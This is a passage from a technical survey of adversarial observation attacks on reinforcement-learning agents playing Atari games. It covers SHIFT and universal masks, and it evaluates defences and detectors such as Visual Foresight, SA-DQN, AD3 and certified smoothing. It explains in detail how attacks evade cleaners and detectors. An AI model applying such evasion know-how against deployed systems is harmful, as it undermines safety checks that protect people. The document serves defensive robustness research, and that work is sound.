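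The rule made each decision 2 to 34 times slower, depending on the task. On the small grid it also made the agent so cautious that, without any attacker, the average return fell from 7 to −687, lower than an undefended agent's return against its own attackers. The belief still contained three or four cells on average, often including one near the bomb, and about 70% of episodes reached the step limit. An error of one cell is large on a 5×5 grid, and CartPole showed no such drop in return.

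Sun and Zheng had left open whether an attacker could exploit the belief itself. An attacker could do so on the small grid, where the pessimistic agent's average return against its own attackers fell from −159 to −435 when those attackers could observe the belief as well as the true state.

### Attacks that change what the image shows

Diffusion cleaners work well against noise because the perturbed image still shows the true situation. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they succeed because the attacks are weak, not because the defences are strong. Even with a perturbation budget of 15/255, PGD leaves every car and pedestrian in place. The paper's attack, SHIFT, removes or moves such objects while keeping the image realistic. Xiaolin Sun and Zheng, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier designed DP-DQN.

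SHIFT also uses a diffusion model, which the attacker trains on clean play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, two adjustments guide each denoising step. One pushes the image towards making the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. The other uses an autoencoder trained on clean frames to keep the image realistic.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on the true history, so the frame stays close to the real scene but may leave out a pedestrian. SHIFT-I bases it on the false frames the victim has already received, so the victim sees an episode that makes sense from frame to frame but gradually drifts away from the real one. For example, a driving agent may see that it has passed a crossing it has not yet reached.

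The table gives results for DP-DQN in Freeway, averaged over ten episodes. The similarity score is 1 when the altered image is identical to the true one.

| Attack | Return | Steps with a changed action | Similarity to the true image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 0.589 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.824 |
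| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 |

Rotation changed more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O but did less harm, so the fooling rate is misleading here too. Sun and Zheng also noted that an agent that keeps moving forward in Freeway scores about 21. DP-DQN was therefore hardly better under SHIFT-O than an agent that ignores the traffic, and it was much worse under SHIFT-I.

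The other defences did badly too. These are the average returns when SHIFT attacked every step:

| Defence | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DQN) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
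| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Sun and colleagues adapted DMBP to images for this test. A cleaner can do little against SHIFT because a realistic false frame contains no noise to remove. The worst-case rule doesn't help either if the cleaned images are all variations of the false scene.

SHIFT breaks the defences only outside the threat model they were designed for. Moving a car changes a few pixels by much more than 15/255, so SHIFT exceeds the ℓ∞ budget, even though its images resemble the true ones more closely than PGD's do. The fake ball that Huang and colleagues produced in Pong exploited the same difference between distance measures. A good score under ℓ∞ attacks is therefore little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can redraw a small part of the screen. Testing the claim that noise fails because it leaves the scene unchanged also requires a PGD attack that takes the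 cleaner into account. If the attacker computed the noise for the Q-network alone, it could fail because the attack ignored the cleaner.

SHIFT is also slow, taking about 0.2 seconds to generate each false frame. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but at 60 frames a second, 12 Pong frames pass in that time. Sun and colleagues also ran two detectors based on the change from one frame to the next. Both flagged PGD at 15/255, but neither flagged SHIFT. However, one trusted observation of the true scene would expose SHIFT-I.

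SHIFT computes a new image for each state and has to observe the true state to do so. It shows the limits of testing with norm-bounded noise, but it is not evidence about universal perturbations, because a fixed mask cannot make a ball or a car appear to move with the game.

### A constant mask in the remembered frames

A universal mask has a different advantage against a cleaner that uses earlier frames to correct the current one. If the attacker adds the mask from the first frame, those earlier frames contain it too. The effect on the cleaner mostly has to be inferred, because no one appears to have published a test of a trained universal mask against DMBP or DP-DQN.

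| Cleaner | Input | Output | What it assumes about the past | Likely effect of a constant mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding, blur or autoencoder | Current observation | Altered observation | Nothing | Same as for a per-state perturbation of the same shape |
| Average of three frames | Last three frames | One averaged frame | Errors differ between frames | Passes through unchanged |
| Visual Foresight | Current frame, earlier frames and actions | Current or predicted frame | Earlier frames are accurate | May enter the prediction |
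| DMBP | Perturbed state, last action, earlier estimates | One estimated state | Earlier estimates are accurate | May persist if present from the start |
| Exact belief | Observations and actions so far | A set of possible states | Every error was within the budget | The set stays valid but may not shrink |
| DP-DQN as published | Current observation | A set of cleaned images | Nothing | Same as for a per-state perturbation of the same shape |

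For Visual Foresight, the outcome depends on how the prediction network handles a pattern absent from its training data. The network may copy the mask along with the rest of the static background. The predicted and received frames then lead to similar actions, so the alarm does not go off and the agent acts on the masked frame. If the network instead drops the mask, the defence works as intended. The mask may also spoil the prediction, so the agent acts on a bad image even when the alarm goes off. Tekgul and Asokan's explanation for their stolen agent's mistakes fits this last case.

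When the mask first appears matters for DMBP. A mask that appears halfway through an episode is inconsistent with the clean estimates in the model's memory, whereas the memory may be consistent with a mask that is present from the start.

On state vectors, there is a stronger argument that memory alone can't remove a constant error. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, studied sensors that are off by the same unknown amount b throughout an episode, through natural drift and not an attack. A single observation o = s + b fits infinitely many pairs of state and error. The changes from one step to the next don't reveal the error either, because it cancels:

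$$o_t-o_{t-1}=(s_t+b)-(s_{t-1}+b)=s_t-s_{t-1}$$

The same thing happens to the agent in the row of cells if it always appears one cell to the right of its true position. In cell 4 it observes 5, so it could be in 4, 5 or 6. It then steps right and observes 6, which allows 5, 6 and 7, the same cells it could have reached from 4, 5 and 6. The belief never narrows as long as the agent keeps moving freely. An end wall would help narrow it, because the agent would stop earlier or later than its apparent position suggested.

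FORL, a method by Ada and colleagues, ignores absolute positions and gives a diffusion model only the changes in observation and the actions. In a maze, for example, an agent that moves north three times and then hits a wall must have started three steps south of one. The model uses such clues to propose candidate positions, which FORL combines with a forecast of the error based on earlier episodes. In a large maze, FORL scored an average of 38.8, compared with 12.1 for DMBP using the same forecast and 3.5 for a policy with no correction. An attacker wouldn't supply past masks to forecast from, but the diffusion model alone still improved the uncorrected policy's score by 151% across their tests.

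Venkatesh and colleagues tested something close to a universal attack by adding constant errors to CartPole's two pole sensors and recording the worst result from nine combinations. With ε = 0.05, the ordinary agent's return fell from 500 to 179, while the agent with an exact belief and the worst-case rule still scored 429. An attack that looked one step ahead and chose a new error at every step lowered the ordinary agent's return only to 403. The constant error was therefore the harder test for the ordinary agent, though it was selected after all nine combinations had been tried. With ε = 0.10, on only two seeds, the belief-based agent's return fell to 140 under constant errors.

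A cleaner can recognise a mask on a Pong screen as foreign, even if the mask has been there from the start, because the game never produces such an image. It can't recognise a constant error in a state vector's position in this way, because the result is another valid position.

Sun and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this in Pong. They applied the same alteration to the observations throughout the game, using transformations that Ezgi Korkmaz had proposed as attacks. The version of DMBP they tested conditions on the altered history, yet it achieved a return of 20 under a change of brightness and contrast, 17.8 under a small shift of the image and 14.6 under a one-degree rotation. An undefended agent lost almost every rally in all three cases. These alterations are an easier test than masks optimised against a policy, but the results show that a diffusion cleaner can still work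 when the remembered frames are altered.

A developer could also borrow FORL's idea and give the policy the differences between consecutive frames. UAP-O adds the same pattern to every frame, so subtraction would cancel it exactly, except at pixels that reach the limits of black or white. Subtraction would not always cancel UAP-S, because its pattern varies with a frame's position in the stack. Anything that stands still, including the agent's own paddle, would also disappear from the policy's input. An attacker could respond by alternating between two masks.

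## Three defences tested against universal perturbations

Tekgul and Marchal tested their universal masks on agents with two existing defences, Visual Foresight and SA-DQN, and then built their own detector, AD3. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from earlier ones, and SA-DQN is trained with a penalty on changes of action. Their paper first appeared in June 2021 and was last revised in September 2022, so most of the newer defences are missing. They mention RADIAL-RL but did not test it. They also dismissed ordinary adversarial training without testing it, because Zhang and colleagues had reported poor results and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had retrained image classifiers with little success.

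### Agents, budgets and returns

The attacked agents were DQN agents for Pong and Freeway, because earlier studies of both defences had used these games. The undefended agents already performed very poorly under attack at ε = 0.01, so Tekgul and Marchal added budgets of 0.02 and 0.05. At these budgets, the undefended agents averaged at most −19.8 in Pong and 4.0 in Freeway under attack.

Tekgul and Marchal wrote their own version of Visual Foresight. It predicts every fourth frame from the previous three, and they set its alarm threshold to 0.01 to get the best detection and recovery. For SA-DQN, they downloaded the agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained at ε = 1/255, or about 0.004. These agents take one frame at a time as input, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack on them.

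The new tests used larger perturbations against both defences than their designers had. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tested Visual Foresight only at ε = 0.003, against FGSM and two other per-state attacks. The smallest budget in the new tests was more than three times as large.

The table gives average returns over ten episodes.

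| Game and defence | ε | No attack | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| | 0.02 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.7 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| | 0.05 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | 0.02 | 21.0 | −14.6 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
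| | 0.05 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| | 0.02 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 4.4 |
| | 0.05 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 0.01 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| | 0.02 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
| | 0.05 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

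### What defeated Visual Foresight

Visual Foresight fully protected the Pong agent from FGSM, even at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.01, UAP-S and UAP-O each brought the return close to zero, so games ended almost level. OSFW(U) made the agent lose every rally, as if it had no defence.

Lin and colleagues assumed that perturbations in the earlier frames would hardly affect the prediction, since an attacker crafts them to fool the policy, not the prediction network. The FGSM results fit this assumption, but the OSFW and OSFW(U) results suggest that it is not enough for detection. Even a perfect prediction would replace only the newest of the policy's four input frames. The other three come from memory and still carry the mask. The input with the received frame and the input with the predicted frame therefore share three masked frames, and both may lead to the same bad action without setting off the alarm.

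The OSFW results also suggest that the mask can defeat Visual Foresight without being present from the start. OSFW uses the first frames of an episode to collect gradients, so Visual Foresight begins with a clean memory, yet the Pong agent still ended at −19.7. Three attacked frames are enough to fill the memory that the prediction network uses, so a clean start helps for a few decisions at most.

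A badly trained prediction network could be another explanation. Lin and colleagues compared networks saved at different points in training and found that more accurate ones detected attacks better. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge this dependence but do not give the accuracy of their own network. However, with a poor network the agent would probably have lost some points under FGSM too, and it lost none.

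These results do not support the idea that critical-state filtering makes a universal attack a harder test. OSFW(U), which uses unfiltered data, did more damage to Visual Foresight than UAP-S or UAP-O in both games at all three budgets. But OSFW(U) changes more pixels by the full ε, and this alone may explain the extra damage. A simple check would be to set every non-zero entry in the finished UAP-S mask to ε or −ε, keeping its sign, and run the test again.

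Tekgul and Marchal give two assessments of Visual Foresight, and neither fits the whole table. They describe it as effective against FGSM and UAP-S but not very effective against the other attacks, and in a later talk they call it ineffective against universal perturbations. A return of 0.7 in Pong is hardly a recovery, but the Freeway agent still scored 29.0 under UAP-S at the largest budget, three points below its score without an attack.

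Even the middling Freeway scores may overstate how well the defence works. Under OSFW(U) at ε = 0.01, the agent using Visual Foresight scored 20.9, about two thirds of the clean return. An agent can score as much by always moving forward, without looking at the screen.

### SA-DQN outside its training budget

At ε = 0.01, no attack reduced SA-DQN's performance in either game, although this perturbation budget is 2.6 times the one it was trained for. The universal masks that severely reduced the performance of undefended agents had no measurable effect on SA-DQN.

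In Pong, the defence no longer protected the agent at 0.02, about five times the training budget. FGSM also broke the agent, reducing its return to −14.6, so the failure is not specific to universal perturbations. The masks lowered the return further, to about −21, but the FGSM results varied a lot between episodes (standard deviation 8.8), and the six-point gap is only about twice the standard error. At 0.05, nearly 13 times the training budget, every attack brought the Pong agent to within half a point of the minimum.

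A developer who expected perturbations of 0.02 would normally train for 0.02. Tekgul and Marchal note that larger training budgets led to poor performance but give no figures, so it is hard to tell whether SA-DQN has a real limit in Pong or just needs better tuning. The experiment shows that this particular agent stops being robust somewhere between 0.01 and 0.02.

In Freeway, SA-DQN performed well at 0.02, but its return fell to between 20.9 and 21.1 at 0.05 under every attack. Tekgul and Marchal call this a drastic loss of effectiveness, though the agent still scored far more than an undefended one. All five returns are almost exactly what an agent gets by always moving forward, so the perturbed agent may have stopped reacting to the traffic. If so, the remaining 21 points come from how the game works and are little evidence of robustness. Counting the actions the agent took would show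 whether this happened.

The two defences are hard to compare because they protect agents with different inputs. Visual Foresight sits in front of a network that takes four frames, all of which a constant mask can perturb, while SA-DQN takes only one. The undefended agents in the experiment also take four frames, so SA-DQN differs from them in both training method and input. A single frame does not protect an agent by itself, since the ordinary one-frame agents of Zhang and colleagues lost every rally of Pong under PGD at 1/255. A fair comparison would still need either a four-frame SA-DQN agent or a one-frame agent with Visual Foresight, which would have to keep earlier frames just for the prediction.

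### A larger budget cannot help the defender

In Pong with Visual Foresight, the return under UAP-S rises from 0.7 to 9.4 when the budget doubles. The Freeway return rises from 22.9 to 24.0 and then to 29.0. If these numbers measured the worst that an attacker could do, this would be impossible. Every mask that is allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so an attacker with the larger budget can always use the old mask again. With J(δ) for the agent's expected return under mask δ,

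$$\varepsilon_1\le\varepsilon_2\quad\Rightarrow\quad\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_2}J(\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_1}J(\delta)$$

The rise is too large to come from variation between episodes. In Pong, the averages differ by 8.7 points, while the standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.8 give standard errors of only about 0.5 and 0.3 over ten episodes. The rise could come from chance in computing the masks, since a different order of training states gives a different mask. Whatever the cause, the masks at 0.02 and 0.05 were not the strongest available, so the returns overstate how well the defence works.

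Two things could explain why a bigger budget gave a weaker attack. First, the search stops once the mask fools the undefended network in 95% of the recorded states. With looser clipping, it may reach that threshold early and leave much of the extra budget unused. Second, a mask that changes the action probabilities more is easier for Visual Foresight to detect, and the search did not take the defence into account. Tekgul and Marchal do not discuss this result.

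The same reasoning applies to different kinds of mask that share a budget. A UAP-S mask can use a different pattern for each of the four frames or repeat one pattern four times, as UAP-O does, so the best UAP-S mask does at least as much damage as the best UAP-O mask. But in Pong with a budget of 0.05, the agent's return was 7.6 under UAP-S and −14.1 under UAP-O. It was −21.0 under OSFW(U), whose masks are also permitted UAP-S masks.

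The next table corrects the returns under Visual Foresight by allowing the attacker to reuse any mask from the experiment that fits the budget.

| Game | ε | UAP-S as measured | Best UAP-S mask so far | Best universal mask so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −21.0 |
| | 0.02 | 9.4 | 0.7 | −21.0 |
| | 0.05 | 7.6 | 0.7 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| | 0.02 | 24.0 | 22.9 | 4.4 |
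| | 0.05 | 29.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 |

The last column matters most to a defender. By that measure, Visual Foresight gave no protection in Pong at any tested budget, and almost none in Freeway at budgets of 0.02 and above. Where the score is above the minimum, the true worst case may be even lower.

Per-state attacks should pass the same check, because a fixed mask is a special case of them. FGSM fails it badly here. It left the Pong agent with Visual Foresight at a score of 21.0, so the defence would have looked perfect if tested with FGSM alone, but a fixed mask with the same budget lowered the agent's score to −21.0.

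Newer attacks can fail the check too. On the simulated walking task, Wang and colleagues tried four existing attacks that compute a new perturbation for every frame. Each left the undefended DreamerV3 agent with a higher return (773 to 935) than the universal mask did (731), so none of the four can have been close to the worst case. In Pong, three of the four did more damage than the mask, though only one by a wide margin. Testing a defence therefore requires both types of attack.

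### How AD3 detects an attack

AD3 (Action Distribution Divergence Detector) monitors the agent's actions rather than the image. Tekgul and Marchal observed that in normal play, how often one action follows another tends to stay about the same from episode to episode, and that an attack disturbs this pattern.

The defender first runs the agent for 12 episodes in a safe environment and counts how often each action follows each other action. If N(a, a′) is the number of times that a′ came directly after a, the learned probability is

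$$p_{\text{learned}}(a'\mid a)=\frac{N(a,a')}{\sum_b N(a,b)}$$

During deployment, AD3 keeps the same counts for the current episode and measures how far they have moved from the learned ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After a given action a, this is

$$D(a)=\sum_{a'}p_{\text{now}}(a'\mid a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{now}}(a'\mid a)}{p_{\text{learned}}(a'\mid a)}$$

Suppose "up" normally follows "up" 80% of the time and "down" follows it 20% of the time. If an attack makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. It would be zero if the pattern had not changed.

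The defender then runs another 24 clean episodes and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the divergences in them. At the 100th percentile, which Tekgul and Marchal use for Pong, the threshold is the largest divergence in any of the 24 episodes. Early in an episode there are few actions to count and the divergence is high even without an attack, so AD3 waits for a number of steps before it starts checking. It raises the alarm when the divergence stays above the threshold for most of a time window. (The paper describes the last parameter, r, as a percentage by which the divergence exceeds the threshold, but the values it lists, from 0.6 to 1.0, make more sense as the share of steps in the window.)

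AD3 takes little compute to run, learns the normal pattern without examples of attacks, and does not depend on how visible the mask is. But it is slow. For Pong, it waits 400 steps and then uses a window of 200. If each step is one decision lasting four game frames, the alarm comes after about 40 seconds of play, and the agent has been losing points all that time.

AD3 also needs a finite list of actions to count, so Tekgul and Marchal tested it only on the three Atari games, not on the robots.

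### Precision, recall and tuning

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD3 on DQN, A2C and PPO agents in three games, at ε = 0.01, over ten episodes. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of attacked episodes in which an alarm went off. In Pong, both were 1.0 for every agent and every attack. The table gives precision, then recall, for the other two games.

| Game and agent | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
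|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway, A2C | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway, PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| Breakout, DQN | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Breakout, A2C | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
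| Breakout, PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, AD3 detects all known adversarial perturbations against these policies. In their conference slides, however, Tekgul and Marchal say that AD3 is not effective in Breakout, where it has a high false positive rate for the DQN and PPO agents.

Breakout is difficult for AD3 because an agent under attack can lose within 112 steps. AD3 therefore has to start checking after 60 steps and decide within a window of 40, before the action counts have settled, so clean episodes look suspicious too.

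The missed attacks are harder to explain. Tekgul and Marchal say that recall is low where the attack changes few actions, as few as 20% to 30% in some episodes, and the agent keeps a high return. Missing a harmless attack would matter little. Their explanation fits OSFW(U) against the PPO agent in Freeway, but not FGSM against the DQN agent there. FGSM reduced that agent's return to 0.0, yet AD3 missed the attack in two episodes out of ten. In Breakout, AD3 missed eight of ten OSFW(U) attacks on the DQN agent, at a budget where, according to the same paper, every attack destroyed the agent's performance.

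The false alarms in Breakout also suggest that ten episodes are too few. With ten attacked episodes, a precision of 0.7 at full recall means about four false alarms. When precision and recall are both 0.2, there are two correct alarms and about eight false ones. The choice of attack cannot explain this difference, because false alarms come from clean episodes, and the DQN agent had the same detector settings throughout. Unless the number of clean episodes differed a lot between the small test sets, the false-alarm rate must have.

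Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If the Breakout tests had as many clean episodes as attacked ones, AD3 raised a false alarm in about 40% of the clean ones. At that rate, if only one episode in a hundred were attacked, about 2.5% of the alarms would be correct, even if AD3 caught every attack.

The scores are probably a little too high as well. Tekgul and Marchal searched a grid of parameter values for each game and agent and kept the ones with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Calculating F1 requires attacked episodes, so AD3's settings depend on examples of the attacks even though it learns only from clean play. The paper does not describe a separate set of episodes for the final scores. Each agent did keep the same settings for all five attacks, and in Pong all three agents shared them, but a defender would still need to test those settings on an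 attack that wasn't used to choose them.

Tekgul and Marchal designed AD3 for attacks that perturb the whole episode, and they concede two ways around it. An attacker who knows about the detector could perturb fewer steps, or could use a few well-chosen perturbations to lure the agent into a particular state. They add that attacking less often does less damage. That is true of an attacker who skips steps at random, but the strategically timed attack from 2017 did as much damage on average by perturbing a quarter of the steps as by perturbing all of them. That attack used per-state perturbations, so a universal mask switched on only at critical moments might do less damage. Nobody appears to have tried this against AD3.

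### When an alarm counts as not losing

AD3 does not restore the agent's return, so Tekgul and Marchal compare it with the other defences by losing rate, the share of ten Pong games in which the computer opponent reaches 21 points first. If AD3 raises an alarm before the game ends, the agent suspends play, and the game does not count as a loss.

| Defence | ε | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
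|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 and 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| | 0.02 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| SA-DQN | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AD3 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without an attack, the losing rate was zero in every case.

Return and losing rate can lead to opposite conclusions about the same defence. With Visual Foresight under UAP-S at 0.01, the agent's 21-point margin fell by about 20 points, which is a serious failure by return but a perfect result by losing rate. Losing rate counts a 21–20 win the same as a 21–0 win, so it hides nearly all of the damage until the agent starts to lose.

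These two results also contradict each other slightly. An agent that wins a finished game of Pong gets a return of at least 1, so ten such wins cannot average 0.7. The two measurements may come from different sets of ten games, or some games may have stopped before either side reached 21.

The losing rates of zero in AD3's row add no information beyond its recall of 1.0 in Pong at ε = 0.01. A game with an alarm does not count as a loss, so an agent that is 20 points behind when the alarm comes, and would have lost 21–0, gets the same credit as one that plays normally. A detector that raised an alarm in every game, attacked or not, would also have a losing rate of zero. AD3 did not do this in Pong, where its precision was 1.0, but in Breakout its false alarms would improve its score on this measure.

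Whether suspending the game is a success depends on what the defender loses by stopping. In a game played for money, stopping could save the stake. A car on a motorway, however, cannot always stop safely. An attacker who can set off the alarm at will can also keep the agent from ever finishing its task, which is one of the attacker's aims in Tekgul and Marchal's definition of an untargeted attack.

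Tekgul and Marchal use the comparison to argue for combining detection with recovery, but they tested each defence separately, and a combination could behave differently. Visual Foresight changes which actions the agent takes, so AD3 would have to relearn the normal pattern with Visual Foresight running. SA-DQN is a different agent with its own normal pattern, and it is an open question how well AD3 would detect the masks that defeat SA-DQN at 0.02.

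## Certificates and what they guarantee against a constant perturbation

A defence that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can push the agent's performance below a stated level. It therefore covers every universal mask within that budget, including those nobody has computed.

Some certificates guarantee that, in a single state, the agent will take the same action for every input within a given distance. Others guarantee that the return over a whole episode will stay above a bound, even if some actions change. If the agent's action is certified at every step of an episode, its return is also unchanged, because it passes through exactly the same states. But if one step is uncertified, the attacker may lead the agent into states that nobody has checked.

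### Interval bounds and CARRL

The most direct way to certify an action is to follow a whole range of inputs through the network. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, each pixel lies within ε of the value the agent received. Suppose the inputs to a layer have centres c and may each differ from them by up to r. If the layer computes Wx + b, its outputs have

$$\text{centres } Wc+b,\qquad \text{maximum differences } |W|\,r$$

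where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so one applies it to both ends of each range. Repeating this for every layer gives a lower and an upper limit for each Q-value. If the lower limit for one action is above the upper limits for all the others, no perturbation within the budget can change the action.

These limits are safe but often too wide. Suppose two units pass on the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculation treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Convex relaxation, which SA-DQN uses in training, is usually tighter. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) notes that both methods need too much time and memory for complex networks or high-dimensional data.

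CARRL (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) uses such limits while the agent is acting. The agent takes the action with the highest lower limit, according to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026). This resembles the worst-case rule of belief-enriched Q-learning, but without memory of earlier observations. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that CARRL guarantees only the network's estimate of the return. If the network overrates an action, the guaranteed value is too high as well.

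An ℓ∞ certificate suits universal masks well in one respect, because a mask with ε = 0.01 needs a budget of 0.01 regardless of image size or episode length.

### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. The agent makes many copies of its input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs the network on all of them. Each copy votes for an action, and the agent takes the winner. Let p₁ be the winner's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's. The agent's action cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

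$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right]$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula works because moving the input by a distance d moves the centre of the noise by d/σ standard deviations. The winner's share is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). These limits are equal at d = R. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.128.

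CROP (2021) averages the Q-values of the noisy copies of the observation instead of counting votes. To calculate a certified radius, it needs the lowest and highest Q-values the network can produce. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example with two actions whose average Q-values are 3 and −3. The certified radius is 0.086 if all Q-values lie between −3.5 and 3.5, but only 0.007 if they can lie anywhere between −10 and 10. CROP estimates the range from sampled episodes, so if the true range is wider, the certified radius is too large.

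Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by using votes in their own agent, S-DQN. They report certified radii of 0.104 in Pong and 0.113 in Freeway, both with σ = 0.1. These are close to the maximum their procedure allows. With 100 noisy copies, their allowance for sampling error subtracts 0.12 from the winner's share of the votes and adds 0.12 to the runner-up's, so even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.116. With 10,000 copies the maximum would be about 0.225, but each decision would need 100 times as many network evaluations.

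### Certifying the return of a whole episode

Kumar and colleagues certify the return directly. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds noise to each new observation once and acts on the result, without a vote. The attacker has one ℓ2 budget for the entire episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t}\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le B$$

The attacker may spread its perturbation budget evenly across frames or save it for critical moments. Each frame's perturbation counts against the budget once, when the frame first arrives, and stays in the agent's memory. This accounting matches UAP-O, but it matches UAP-S only if consecutive stacks share no frames.

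To compute the certificate, the developer runs the noisy agent for many clean episodes and counts how often it reaches a chosen return. If it does so with probability at least p, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

An agent that wins 99% of the time without an attack will win at least 91% of the time if B equals σ, 63% if B is 2σ, and 25% if B is 3σ. Applying the formula to every possible return gives a lower bound on the average return.

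The proof is harder than for a single image because the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has drawn, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues prove that even an attacker who adapts in this way cannot push the probability below the bound. A universal mask makes the proof easier, since the attacker fixes it before seeing any noise, but the bound stays the same because it depends only on the perturbation's total length.

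In CartPole and a version of Pong shortened to one rally, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return was higher than the measured return of an undefended agent under attack. The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong. Kumar and colleagues explain that the bound allows for games in which one perturbation affects all later rewards, whereas Pong rallies hardly affect each other.

### Higher bounds and better agents

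*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) computes the bound on the average return by solving a convex optimisation problem instead of working through a series of return thresholds. It reports higher bounds than policy smoothing on CartPole and Freeway, and extends the method to ℓ1 budgets and to attacks that change a limited number of actions. Kumar and colleagues had shown that their policy-smoothing bound is the best possible without assumptions about the game, so if both methods are correct, the improvement must come from how they estimate returns from a limited number of episodes.

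A larger problem was that most agents could not play with the noise. According to Sun and colleagues, SA-DQN lost every rally of Pong at σ = 0.1 even without an attack. S-DQN therefore puts a denoiser in front of an existing Q-network and trains the denoiser to restore the clean image and keep the Q-values accurate.

The next table gives certified returns when every frame has the same ℓ2 budget. Each episode has 2,500 frames, so the whole-episode budget B is √2,500 = 50 times the per-frame budget shown.

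| Game and agent | No attack | 0.001 per frame | 0.003 per frame | 0.005 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, S-DQN built on DQN | 20.4 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Pong, S-DQN built on RADIAL-RL | 21.0 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
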